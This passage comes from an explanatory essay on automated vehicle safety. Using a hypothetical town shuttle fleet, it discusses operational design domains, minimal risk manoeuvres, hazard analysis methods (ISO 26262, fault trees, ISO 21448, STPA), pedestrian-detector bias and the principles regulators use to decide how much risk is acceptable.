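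The Commission also leaves open how far a vehicle may travel in search of a safer place. A shuttle with a failing sensor could stop at once in the traffic lane or continue for 200 m to a lay-by. Somebody has to decide in advance how much risk from driving with poor sensors to accept in order to avoid the risk of standing in the lane. China has settled part of this for Level 3 vehicles, which still have a person to fall back on. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a mandatory standard published in July 2026 requires them to be able to change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre.

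*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU rules in March 2026. It changed some definitions and added an annex on automated parking but did not change Annex II, so points 3 and 5 still apply as the Commission wrote them in 2022.

### Narrow and wide domains

The new annex on parking shows what a manufacturer gains from a narrow ODD. It covers vehicles that park themselves in parking areas at no more than 30 km/h. In these conditions the European Commission was willing to require that the vehicle avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path as it drives forward. It also chose parking as the first use for which it would lift the cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, which still applies to other driverless vehicles under a small-series scheme.

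A wide ODD is more useful but requires evidence about more situations. If the manufacturer adds night driving to the shuttle's ODD, it has to show that the shuttle can detect a cyclist without lights, and do so in rain as well as in dry weather. Five attributes with three ranges each already give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. (For some tasks, such as general help in people's homes, it may be impossible to define an ODD at all.)

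A narrower ODD is not always safer. A shuttle with a rain limit of 1 mm per hour will reach the limit more often than one with a limit of 5 mm, and each time it has to stop. A narrow ODD can therefore replace the risk of driving in rain with the risk of standing in a road in rain. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, suggest that manufacturers consider this when they set the ODD. If a vehicle can drive safely on a stretch of road but could not stop there at acceptable risk, they think the ODD should probably exclude that stretch. For the shuttle, this might rule out a narrow bridge.

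They also describe two options that other researchers have proposed between full operation and a stop. A "restricted ODD" is a smaller version of the original in which a vehicle with reduced abilities can still operate. A "µODD" covers an infrequent situation in which the vehicle operates with more limited capabilities, such as driving slowly in freezing conditions. Both make the service more useful, but the manufacturer has to argue that each reduced mode is safe and that the vehicle switches between modes correctly.

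### What the domain leaves out about people

The ODD covers the presence of pedestrians but not what they do. On a dry morning in June, every reading could be within the limits in the table while teenagers take turns jumping in front of the shuttle to make it brake. The European Commission's non-exhaustive list of conditions that an ADS must recognise includes rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings, type of road and geographical area, but has no entry for people.

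According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, WMG proposed correcting a sentence in draft UN guidance in April 2026 because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. WMG's wording separates behaviour from traffic density and the types of moving object, both of which an ODD can specify.

A manufacturer could still write behaviour into the ODD, for example by stating that pedestrians cross only at marked crossings. The shuttle could not use this limit to stay safe, because it could detect a violation only once somebody was already in the road. The limit would mainly affect blame, since a collision with a person crossing elsewhere would fall outside the ODD and the manufacturer could say it had never claimed the shuttle was safe in that situation. People cross streets wherever it suits them, so the safety claim would leave out much of the danger.

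The EU rules limit this tactic by dealing with behaviour separately. They require the ADS to anticipate what pedestrians and cyclists might do, including those it can't yet see, and to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios within the ODD. A manufacturer that restricts the ODD to dry June mornings therefore still needs to work out what people are likely to do then.

### How domains fail

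Some limits concern things that the vehicle cannot measure. For example, a shuttle may not be able to measure how slippery an icy road is until its wheels slip. The thermometer in the table is a substitute for a friction sensor, but it will miss a patch of ice in the shade of a building when the air is at 4 °C. Fog also degrades some of the sensors that the shuttle may be using to measure visibility.

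Other boundaries may appear too suddenly for the ADS to anticipate. Kröger and Brettin list flash ice, local fog banks and sudden landslides among the reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the shuttle's visibility sensor averages its readings over 10 seconds to avoid false alarms, the shuttle, moving at 25 km/h, will travel almost 70 m into a fog bank before it reacts.

A shuttle that reacts instantly to every apparent exit from its ODD may stop unnecessarily. Tall buildings, for example, can disturb satellite positioning and make a shuttle in the middle of its lane appear to be off the route. For automated parking, the European Commission states that such an apparent exit does not justify a minimal risk condition if the vehicle then confirms that it is inside the ODD. Annex II has no equivalent clause for shuttles. Engineers commonly deal with flickering readings by setting separate limits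 for leaving and re-entering the ODD. For example, the shuttle could stop at 5 mm of rain per hour and resume only after ten minutes below 3 mm per hour.

A stop can also obstruct other people. A single shuttle in a narrow street may block a fire engine, and a rainstorm could stop all 100 shuttles at about the same time. If each is 6 m long, they need at least 600 m of kerb in total. An assessor who examined only one vehicle might miss this problem. Kröger and Brettin, who consider only private cars, mention that a fleet may not find enough space on the roadside. Moving out of the way can also be dangerous. At least one driverless car has worsened a person's injuries by pulling over after a collision.

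The rules on unsafe stopping places are still incomplete. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of an SAE paper, notes that the draft UN text did not define an unsafe stop location or require manufacturers to report stops in one. The UN uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which is perhaps more accurate than "minimal risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom still listed open questions in September 2026 about how to define this condition and what must happen afterwards.

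### Leaving the minimal risk condition

Under point 5, a vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. This works well when the cause was a shower that has passed, but is less helpful when a sensor has broken and the shuttle is blocking a junction.

Kröger and Brettin studied this stage because, as far as they knew, earlier research mostly didn't cover what happens after the vehicle stops. They compiled nearly 30 reasons for a stop and grouped them into failures within the ODD, arrival at its limits, and events that the designers had not considered. For five of the reasons, they drew "scenario trees", which start from the cause and branch at yes-or-no questions, such as whether the vehicle can still move. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. They don't include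 probabilities, so they can be used to find decisions that the rules overlook but not to estimate how often those decisions will arise.

In most of the cases the vehicle could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for. Many branches ended with a temporary return to the road, sometimes with a partly defective ADS, which left a remote operator with a difficult decision. The operator can leave the vehicle where it is, return it to traffic, or move it slowly to a better place, which the paper calls limping.

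If a fault stops a car in a motorway lane, staying there is dangerous, but moving it to the hard shoulder may be too. The connection might drop on the way, the fault might make the car swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may have assumed that it would stay still. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options. The shuttle's operator will usually have an easier choice, since traffic in town is slower, but must still understand the scene quickly, mostly through the sensors of the vehicle that has just had a problem.

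The rules differ on whether a vehicle may resume by itself after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The EU regulation appears to accept the vehicle's own checks as sufficient. Kröger and Brettin report that ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on these manoeuvres, always requires human interaction first. The EU regulation's definitions also let an operator ask a stationary vehicle to move to a nearby preferable location at up to 6 km/h, using whatever performance it has left. Kröger and Brettin therefore slightly overstate the gap when they say that existing rules contain no information on removing a vehicle while the cause of the stop remains. But this provision is hard to reconcile with point 5 of the regulation, which forbids leaving the minimal risk condition until the cause has gone.

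Police officers and firefighters may need to move the shuttle before anyone has repaired it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a British proposal for the UN guidance would let a manufacturer allow for this through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive. The EU rules let a person who is within 10 m of the vehicle and can see it control it manually from outside at up to 6 km/h. Once that person is in place, clearing 50 m of road at that speed takes 30 seconds.

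How long a stop lasts affects the risk as much as how often stops happen. Kröger and Brettin cite an argument by Gyllenhammar and colleagues that whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable depends on how often vehicles stop, how risky the position is, and how quickly somebody resolves it. The 100 shuttles run for a total of 1,200 hours a day. If each makes one such stop per 200 hours, the town will have six a day. If each stop lasts 20 minutes, shuttles will spend a total of two hours a day standing where they shouldn't be. A control centre that resolved each stop in 5 minutes would cut this to half an hour without any change to the vehicles.

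## Finding the hazards

Once the manufacturer has decided where and when the shuttle may run, its engineers look for ways it could hurt someone there. They can use several methods, each of which finds some hazards that the others miss. The methods are easiest to compare on a single hazard, such as the shuttle failing to brake for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

### Rating the hazard under ISO 26262

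ISO 26262 deals with faults. Analysts suppose that the braking function has failed and ask how bad this would be in each driving situation. They give three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, with survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high) and reflects how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and reflects how easily somebody could still prevent the harm.

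Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how strictly the company has to develop the parts in question. (SIL and PL are similar scales for other kinds of machine.) Combinations below A get the label QM, for "quality management", meaning that the company's ordinary quality processes are enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the full table. They give unintended airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D and the failure of both rear lights as an example of ASIL A. These are the rows that matter most for the shuttle:

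| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

A town route nearly always has pedestrians, so exposure is E4. Nobody on board can brake, so controllability is C3. Severity is harder to rate because it depends on who is hit. Most healthy adults would survive being hit at 25 km/h, which suggests S2 and therefore ASIL C, but a frail 85-year-old might not, which suggests S3 and ASIL D. The analysts have to decide which pedestrian to assume, and their choice changes how carefully the company must build the brakes.

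The level also depends on how finely analysts divide up the situations. If they replace "a pedestrian steps out" with twenty narrower descriptions, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in the rain", each one is rarer and might be rated E2. That would lower the level from D to B, although the street is no safer.

### Controllability without a driver

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) describes controllability as the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time, which is an awkward idea for a vehicle that nobody is driving. Rating every fault C3, the least controllable class, is the obvious and cautious solution, but it gives a shuttle with an excellent backup system the same rating as one with no backup.

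Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, propose splitting controllability into two parts. *Transferability* is the vehicle's ability to switch from its main driving system to a backup that reaches a minimal risk condition in time, without creating new hazards. *Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit themselves. Each has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3, and one formula combines them:

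controllability class = min(3, T + penalty),

where T is the transferability class and the penalty is 0 for predictability class P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. For example, the shuttle's backup might usually stop it in time (T1), but pedestrians might find its movements hard to read at dusk (P2). Its controllability class would then be 1 + 1 = 2.

To assess predictability, they look at how unusual the vehicle's movement is, how soon its intention becomes clear, whether its signals match its movement, and how often it jerks or hesitates for no visible reason. The worst of these results determines the class. To assess transferability, they compare the class claimed for the design with the class supported by tests in particular conditions. For example, a backup that normally pulls the vehicle over might only be able to stop it in its lane on a narrow bridge, which would put the backup one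 class lower. The manufacturer would then have to qualify its claim, test further or remove the bridge from the ODD.

Shinde and colleagues offer all this as additional evidence, not as a replacement for the existing rating. This is sensible, because a lower rating could be circular. If the backup reduced controllability from C3 to C1, the braking hazard would fall from ASIL D to ASIL B. The company could then build the backup to the less demanding standard, even though the lower level was justified only if the backup worked. They warn against counting the same backup twice, but are less clear about whether good results can ever lower an ASIL. They write that their score should inform the controllability rating, but also that they do not propose relaxing any ASIL.

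The formula is only illustrative, and nobody has yet calibrated it against real accidents. According to the paper, the two parts can also fail together. For instance, an overloaded computer might both delay the backup and make the shuttle brake erratically.

### Fault trees and shared causes

An ASIL reflects how much the braking hazard matters, but not what might cause it. Analysts can look for causes with a fault tree. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trace the method to Bell Laboratories, which developed it in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile for the US Air Force. The analyst starts with the unwanted event, writes down what could cause it, and joins these causes with AND or OR. The analyst then repeats this for each cause until the events are too basic to break down further.

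A small tree for the shuttle might look like this. The shuttle fails to brake for the pedestrian if:

- the camera misses the pedestrian AND the laser scanner misses the pedestrian, OR
- the planning software receives the detection but does not order braking, OR
- the brakes do not respond.

The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the accident. Here there are three: the two sensor misses together, the planning error alone, and the brake failure alone. Engineers usually worry most about the sets with one member, and might add a second brake circuit so that the failure of one circuit is no longer enough to cause the accident.

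A tree can also carry probabilities. Suppose the camera and the laser scanner each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probability that both sensors miss the same person is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

But the two sensors are on the same vehicle and look at the same street. A parked van can hide a child from both, mud can cover both, and a loose power cable can switch both off. Suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses come from causes like these, which affect both at once. (Engineers call this a beta-factor model, with beta = 0.05.) The probability of a double miss is then

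0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about 5 in 100,000. This is some fifty times worse than the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

If somebody steps out in front of each shuttle once a day, the fleet has 36,500 encounters a year. Both sensors would miss the person about once in 27 years if they failed independently, but nearly twice a year with the shared causes.

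The calculation also affects how to spend money on improvements. Halving both sensors' miss rates would only halve the probability of a double miss, but reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% would cut it to about 11 in a million. Mounting one sensor elsewhere on the vehicle may therefore be better than buying better versions of both. But the 5% is the hardest number to check, because both sensors would miss together only about once in 20,000 encounters. A tester who staged 1,000 encounters would probably see no double miss and learn little about shared causes.

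### When nothing is broken

A camera can miss a pedestrian even when all its parts work. The kind of backup that Shinde and colleagues discuss may not help in that case, because the camera has no fault to report and so nothing triggers the backup.

ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. The analyst looks for an insufficiency and a triggering condition. An insufficiency is a limitation of the system. For example, its image-recognition software may have been trained on very few pictures of people carrying large objects. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns the limitation into dangerous behaviour, such as a man stepping off the kerb carrying a mattress in front of him.

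The standard divides the scenarios a vehicle might meet into four areas, by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult steps out in daylight and the shuttle stops | The man with the mattress, once a test has revealed the problem |
| Unknown | Someone crosses on stilts, which nobody thought of, and the shuttle stops | Two people carry a large mirror across the road, and the camera sees only a reflection of the empty street |

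Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas. They can deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the software, slowing the shuttle near parked vans, or excluding the situation from the ODD. They have to find an unknown one first. (The mirror stopped being unknown when it went into the table.)

Developers can never be sure they have found every hazard. In *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, a chapter in a German handbook on automated driving, Graubohm and Maurer (2024) argue that even a tightly restricted setting contains an unlimited number of distinguishable situations. They add that people may behave differently around driverless vehicles than in today's traffic, so experience with human drivers may be a poor guide.

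ISO 21448 can also apply to functions that look harmless under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm discuss a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard they consider is that the software misjudges the road and the feature switches on where it shouldn't. They rated this QM under ISO 26262 because the driver is still responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they rated it S2 and C2, which was enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. A low exposure rating can reduce an ASIL to QM when a situation is rare, but it doesn't remove the need for this assessment.

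Abbaspour and colleagues then assumed that the remaining risk was too high, so their example supports doing the assessment but does not show how often a QM-rated function turns out to be dangerous.

### Control and feedback

Some accidents come from how parts and people work together. Graubohm and Maurer describe safety as an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system and that nobody can trace directly to individual parts. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that fault trees and other older tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, given how much modern systems depend on computers. She developed a four-step alternative called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

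1. Analysts list the losses that they want to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them. The method's handbook, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), mentions death, injury, property damage and environmental pollution, among others. Suppose that the shuttle team lists injuries to pedestrians and passengers.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The shuttle's driving computer controls the brakes and receives data from the sensors. The remote operator can tell a stopped shuttle to move off, and receives video from it.
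3. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. They work out causal scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might happen.

For the third step, *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes making a separate table of contexts for each command. An analyst might consider "brake" with and without a pedestrian ahead, and on wet and dry roads. The possible problems fall into four types:

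| Type of problem | "Brake" (driving computer) | "Move off" (remote operator) |
|---|---|---|
| Command missing | The shuttle does not brake when a pedestrian steps out | No hazard, if the only losses on the list are injuries to pedestrians and passengers |
| Command unsafe in this context | The shuttle brakes hard for a plastic bag and a standing passenger falls | The shuttle moves while a child is standing at its bumper |
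| Too early or too late | Braking starts one second late, when the shuttle is 7 m closer | The command arrives after somebody has stepped in front |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes release before the pedestrian is clear | The permission to move is still active at the next crossing |

In one causal scenario, the video reaches the operator two seconds late. A child has walked up to the front of the shuttle and is standing too close for the laser scanner to detect, but the operator still sees an empty road and tells the shuttle to move. At 6 km/h, the EU's limit for such moves, the shuttle travels 3.3 m in two seconds, so it could hit the child before the child appears on the operator's screen.

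The video link, the scanner and the operator may all have performed as specified. A fault tree could include this accident, but only if an analyst looking for failures happened to think of it. In STPA, the analyst has to ask what information the operator receives and how it could be wrong. The answer can lead to a requirement, such as preventing the shuttle from moving if the video is more than half a second old.

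STPA can also help with the search that ISO 21448 requires. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of an automated vehicle, started from one hazard and produced 103 distinct loss scenarios. The researchers linked 55 of them to 18 triggering conditions. They found the approach useful early in development, but left open how to check that an analysis was thorough and whether the method would scale. At the same rate, 30 hazards would produce about 3,000 scenarios, which is a lot for an assessor to read carefully.

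### Does STPA find more?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). FMEA works in the opposite direction to a fault tree. The analyst goes through the parts one by one and asks how each could fail and what would happen next. Twenty-one students, in three groups of seven, used the methods to identify software safety requirements. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

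| Method | Mean share of the requirements | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA was the most effective method but the least efficient, because it took longest. But the STPA groups found about 90% more than the fault-tree groups in about 30% more time, so they also found more per minute.

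The percentages are shares of everything the students found with any of the three methods, so they leave out anything that all three missed. They also add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement again if two groups found it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that the students were few and may not represent professionals. The task probably favoured STPA, since analysts use fault trees to explain an event they already have in mind.

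Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found a much smaller difference. They applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and then brakes automatically, so their case is close to the shuttle's. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. They counted 13 common to both, 9 only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA, though this split is approximate because two of the STPA hazards each corresponded to two from FMEA. The two analyses took about the same time. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors, while FMEA also ranked the hazards by risk.

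One author carried out the STPA analysis and another the FMEA, so some of the difference may come from the analysts rather than the methods. Neither analysis found any hazards from human error, which Sulaman and colleagues think may be because the system involves little human input. Their study therefore doesn't test how well STPA handles a human role like the shuttle's remote operator.

Using more than one method seems better justified than replacing the old ones. In Sulaman and colleagues' study, a team that used only STPA would have missed 8 hazards, and a team that used only FMEA would have missed at least 9. For the shuttle, I expect a fault tree to be the best way to find the loose cable that switches off both sensors and to estimate how much it matters. ISO 21448 is well suited to finding the case of the man with the mattress, and STPA is well suited to finding the late video. The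 ISO 26262 ratings reveal few causes but help the team decide which hazards need the most work.

### Losses that nobody listed

The STPA table has a cell for the operator failing to move a shuttle that is blocking an ambulance, but the cell contains no hazard. The patient in the ambulance may die, but the team listed only injuries to pedestrians and passengers, and this failure causes neither.

The other methods are just as likely to miss this harm. If the shuttle stopped correctly, analysts looking for faults under ISO 26262 have nothing to rate. A fault tree covers the delay only if somebody chooses "ambulance delayed" as its starting event. Under ISO 21448, a team that thinks of danger as collisions will probably classify a stationary shuttle as safe. All four methods can include the ambulance if somebody asks about it, and with STPA this takes only one more line in the first step. Choosing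 which losses to consider is therefore a value judgement made in design, before all the technical work.

Unequal detection is harder to notice because the injuries themselves are already on the list. Suppose that one pedestrian in ten is a child, and that the shuttle misses 1 adult in 1,400 but 1 child in 280. Its overall miss rate is

0.9 × 1/1,400 + 0.1 × 1/280 = 1 in 1,000.

This shuttle would meet a requirement to miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, even though it is five times as likely to miss a child.

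There is good evidence that detectors can miss children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports that all eight pedestrian detectors tested did so significantly, with a miss rate that was 20.14% higher for children on average. One possible reason is that children look smaller in the pictures, and the researchers compared the sizes of the people the detectors found with those they missed.

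The evidence on skin tone is mixed. The same eight detectors had similar average miss rates for people with darker and lighter skin, and for men and women, though the researchers suspected that brightness might affect the results. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work that found more misses for people with darker skin. It also tests whether detectors perform differently depending on a pedestrian's posture and how much of the body is hidden, and whether any differences remain after accounting for the person's size in the image.

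These studies test software on camera images. The differences in miss rate between groups could be smaller, or different in other ways, for a shuttle that also has a laser scanner and sees the same person many times as it approaches. The results are a reason to measure the shuttle's own miss rate for each group, but they can't be used to estimate how many more children it would hit.

Once a team lists unequal risk as a loss, the usual methods can address it. Analysts can treat a pedestrian's small size as a triggering condition under ISO 21448, and the manufacturer can set a separate requirement for children. Someone still has to decide which groups to measure and how large a difference to allow.

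Adding losses to the list also creates conflicts between them. The ambulance service wants the operator to clear the road at once, but a child near the bumper is safer if the operator takes another ten seconds to check. Graubohm and Maurer note that the people affected by automated driving often have conflicting interests, which developers have to reconcile during design. They recommend disclosing the remaining risks, and the uncertainties behind them, so the public can debate how much risk to accept. The town could publish the shuttle's list of losses before the engineers start their analysis and ask residents, the ambulance service and local schools what is missing.

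## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Some risk remains after engineers have reduced the hazards they found, and somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 bases this decision on "valid societal moral concepts". Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues point out in *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies* that the standard does not explain what these concepts are. They conclude that functional safety ultimately depends on applied ethics, which is easy to forget because the rest of the standard is so technical.

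Society has no single view of acceptable risk that engineers can look up. Many people accept a risk of injury in professional boxing that they would never accept on a bus. Johnsen and colleagues note that people generally tolerate much more risk when they take it voluntarily, so passengers who choose to board an autonomous shuttle may accept more risk from it than pedestrians who have to share the street with it. Johnsen and colleagues consider majority opinion a fair way to settle disagreements about acceptable risk if the majority has an accurate impression of the risk, which it often doesn't.

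Some governments have a policy called Vision Zero, which aims for no deaths or serious injuries on the road. No vehicle would pass certification if this were a requirement. Johnsen and colleagues suggest instead requiring companies to state each remaining risk, justify it, and plan how to keep reducing it.

### Four acceptance principles

Engineers usually turn the moral question into a test, called an acceptance principle. Four are common in transport.

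**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** comes from British safety law. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. In numbers, a company may leave out a safety measure if

cost > D × deaths prevented × value of preventing one death,

where D is a disproportion factor greater than 1. Suppose an extra scanner on the front bumper costs €3,000 per shuttle, or €300,000 for the fleet, and would prevent 0.09 deaths over its life. If the authority values preventing a death at €3 million, the benefit is €270,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the scanner. With D = 3 the company has to fit it, because the limit is €810,000. If it cost €10,000 per shuttle, the company could leave it out.

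The manufacturer might reach a different answer if it counted only its own costs. Johnsen and colleagues observe that firms that build safety-critical systems are motivated mainly by profit and see risk as a cost, such as liability. If the manufacturer expected to pay €500,000 in compensation per death, the scanner would save it only €45,000.

British guidance combines the cost test with limits on individual risk. A yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is normally intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Regulators generally don't press for further reductions once the risk is below about 1 in a million. The upper limit for workers is higher, at 1 in 1,000, partly because they have some choice about the job.

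**At least as good as the existing system** is a French railway principle, often known by its initials, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*). The test is

risk of the new system ≤ risk of an equivalent existing system.

The comparison is between overall risks, so designers can make one part worse if they improve another enough. The result depends on whether risk is measured per hour or per year. Suppose the 100 shuttles replace 40 minibuses that ran the same 12 hours a day and caused 2 deaths per 10 million hours. If the shuttles cause only 1 death per 10 million hours, they are twice as safe per hour, but they run for two and a half times as many hours in total, so the town can expect 25% more deaths per year. Whether that is "at least as good" may depend on how many more people the shuttles carry.

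**Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** starts from the death rate, leaving out illness, of the age group with the lowest rate, which is children of about 5 to 15. The railway standard EN 50126 puts this at 2 in 10,000 per year. People use many technical systems, so a new one may add only about a twentieth of this figure:

2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.

In a town of 50,000 people who were all equally exposed, this would allow one death every two years, which is not very demanding. It becomes demanding when the risk is concentrated on a few people. (Child death rates in much of Europe have also fallen since engineers chose the figure, so a strict user of the principle would lower the limit.)

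**Positive risk balance** means that automated driving must reduce total harm compared with human driving. A German government ethics commission adopted it in 2017 as a condition for licensing automated vehicles. A broad version of the test is

total harm with the system < total harm without it.

This can include indirect effects, such as whether the shuttles replace car trips, which improves the balance, or trips on a safer train, which makes it worse.

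The principles make different assumptions about what matters:

| Principle | Cost | Consent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Can justify leaving out a safety measure | No role in the cost test; some role in the separate limits for workers and the public | With the next safety measure the company could take |
| At least as good | Cannot justify a higher risk | Assumes that people who tolerated the old system will tolerate an equal risk from the new one | With an equivalent existing system |
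| MEM | Cannot justify exceeding the limit | No role, though the limit protects each person separately | With the death rate of children |
| Positive risk balance | No direct role | People whose risk rises need not agree | With human driving |

Of the four criteria, only ALARP requires a company to keep improving a system that is already safer than its predecessor. The others are easier to use as pass/fail tests. A manufacturer can combine them, for example by using positive risk balance for total risk, MEM for the risk to each person and ALARP for individual safety measures.

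### The European figure

The European Commission's rules define risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD). The Commission kept this definition when it amended the rules in March 2026.

The manufacturer makes the first value judgement, because it defines the acceptance criteria under point 7.1.1 of Annex II. It must take into account the state of the art and, where available, accident data and data on vehicles that people drive competently and carefully. The approval authority then reviews that judgement and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the vehicle to enter service.

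A footnote to this point gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. For the shuttles the calculation is

100 shuttles × 12 hours × 365 days = 438,000 hours a year,

438,000 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.044 deaths a year,

or about one death in 23 years. A town council might find that acceptable. If 1,000 towns bought similar fleets, they could expect about 44 deaths a year between them.

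The European Commission writes that the figure "could be considered" when automated driving systems enter the market, but it is not a legal limit. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar services.

Measuring risk per hour favours slow vehicles. If a shuttle averages 15 km/h including stops, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres. A coach that averages 75 km/h would have to stay below 1.3 deaths per billion kilometres to meet the same hourly figure. Passengers crossing town might reasonably care more about the risk per trip. The hourly figure also counts only deaths, so a shuttle that often braked hard and broke passengers' wrists could still meet it.

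The fleet's expected 0.044 deaths a year could pass or fail the other tests, depending on who bears the risk. If the risk were spread evenly over 50,000 residents, each would face a yearly risk of slightly less than 1 in a million, below the level at which British regulators generally stop pressing for improvements. If it all fell on 2,000 people who cross the route every day, each would face a yearly risk of about 2.2 in 100,000, more than twice the MEM limit.

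### The competent and careful driver

The United Nations chose a different standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises the central requirement as that systems must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) shortens this to a "competent human driver", but omitting "careful" changes the standard.

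Suppose people driving in towns cause an average of 2 deaths per 10 million hours, and careful, sober drivers cause 1. An automated vehicle that causes 1.5 would pass the EU's definition if "a manually driven vehicle" means one with an average driver, but it would fail the UN's comparison with a careful driver. The two standards may be closer in practice because the EU manufacturer also has to consider data on careful driving.

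The UN yardstick appears in two texts from 2026, neither of which automatically binds every country. One is a draft regulation, No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of these countries object within six months. The other is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, each country is expected to start bringing such a regulation into its own law, in whole or in part, but can decline if it explains why in writing.

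An earlier text, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping (as published by the legal database Lexploria), already required systems to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver in conditions that its specific distance rules did not cover. Applying this standard to the whole driving task is harder, because there is no agreed description of everything such a driver does.

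The United Kingdom proposed guidance on this on 31 May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a more detailed proposal, which treats the driver as a general concept and a technology-neutral basis for comparison. Manufacturers would have to explain how they determined and applied the level, taking account of national differences. They could use a "reference driver", a behaviour-based approach or both, and the authorities would not presume that either was better. Anyone who used data on a population of drivers would have to select, process and interpret it appropriately. The UN's working party was due to receive the full guidance document at its session of 14–18 September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

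The choice of approach could change the shuttle's design. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead of a shuttle moving at 25 km/h on a dry road. A simple reference driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². This driver needs 13 m to stop and would hit the child at about 18 km/h. A shuttle that did the same would match the reference driver, even though a shuttle that reacted in half a second, with the same braking, would stop in 9.5 m and miss the child.

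A behaviour-based approach would presumably start from the fact that careful drivers slow down near parked vans before anyone appears. At 15 km/h, even the driver who takes a full second to react can stop in 6.3 m. This approach seems better for the child in this case, although a manufacturer could also build the slowing down into its reference driver. But somebody has to decide how many vans a careful driver slows down for, since a shuttle that slows down for every parked vehicle will be of little use.

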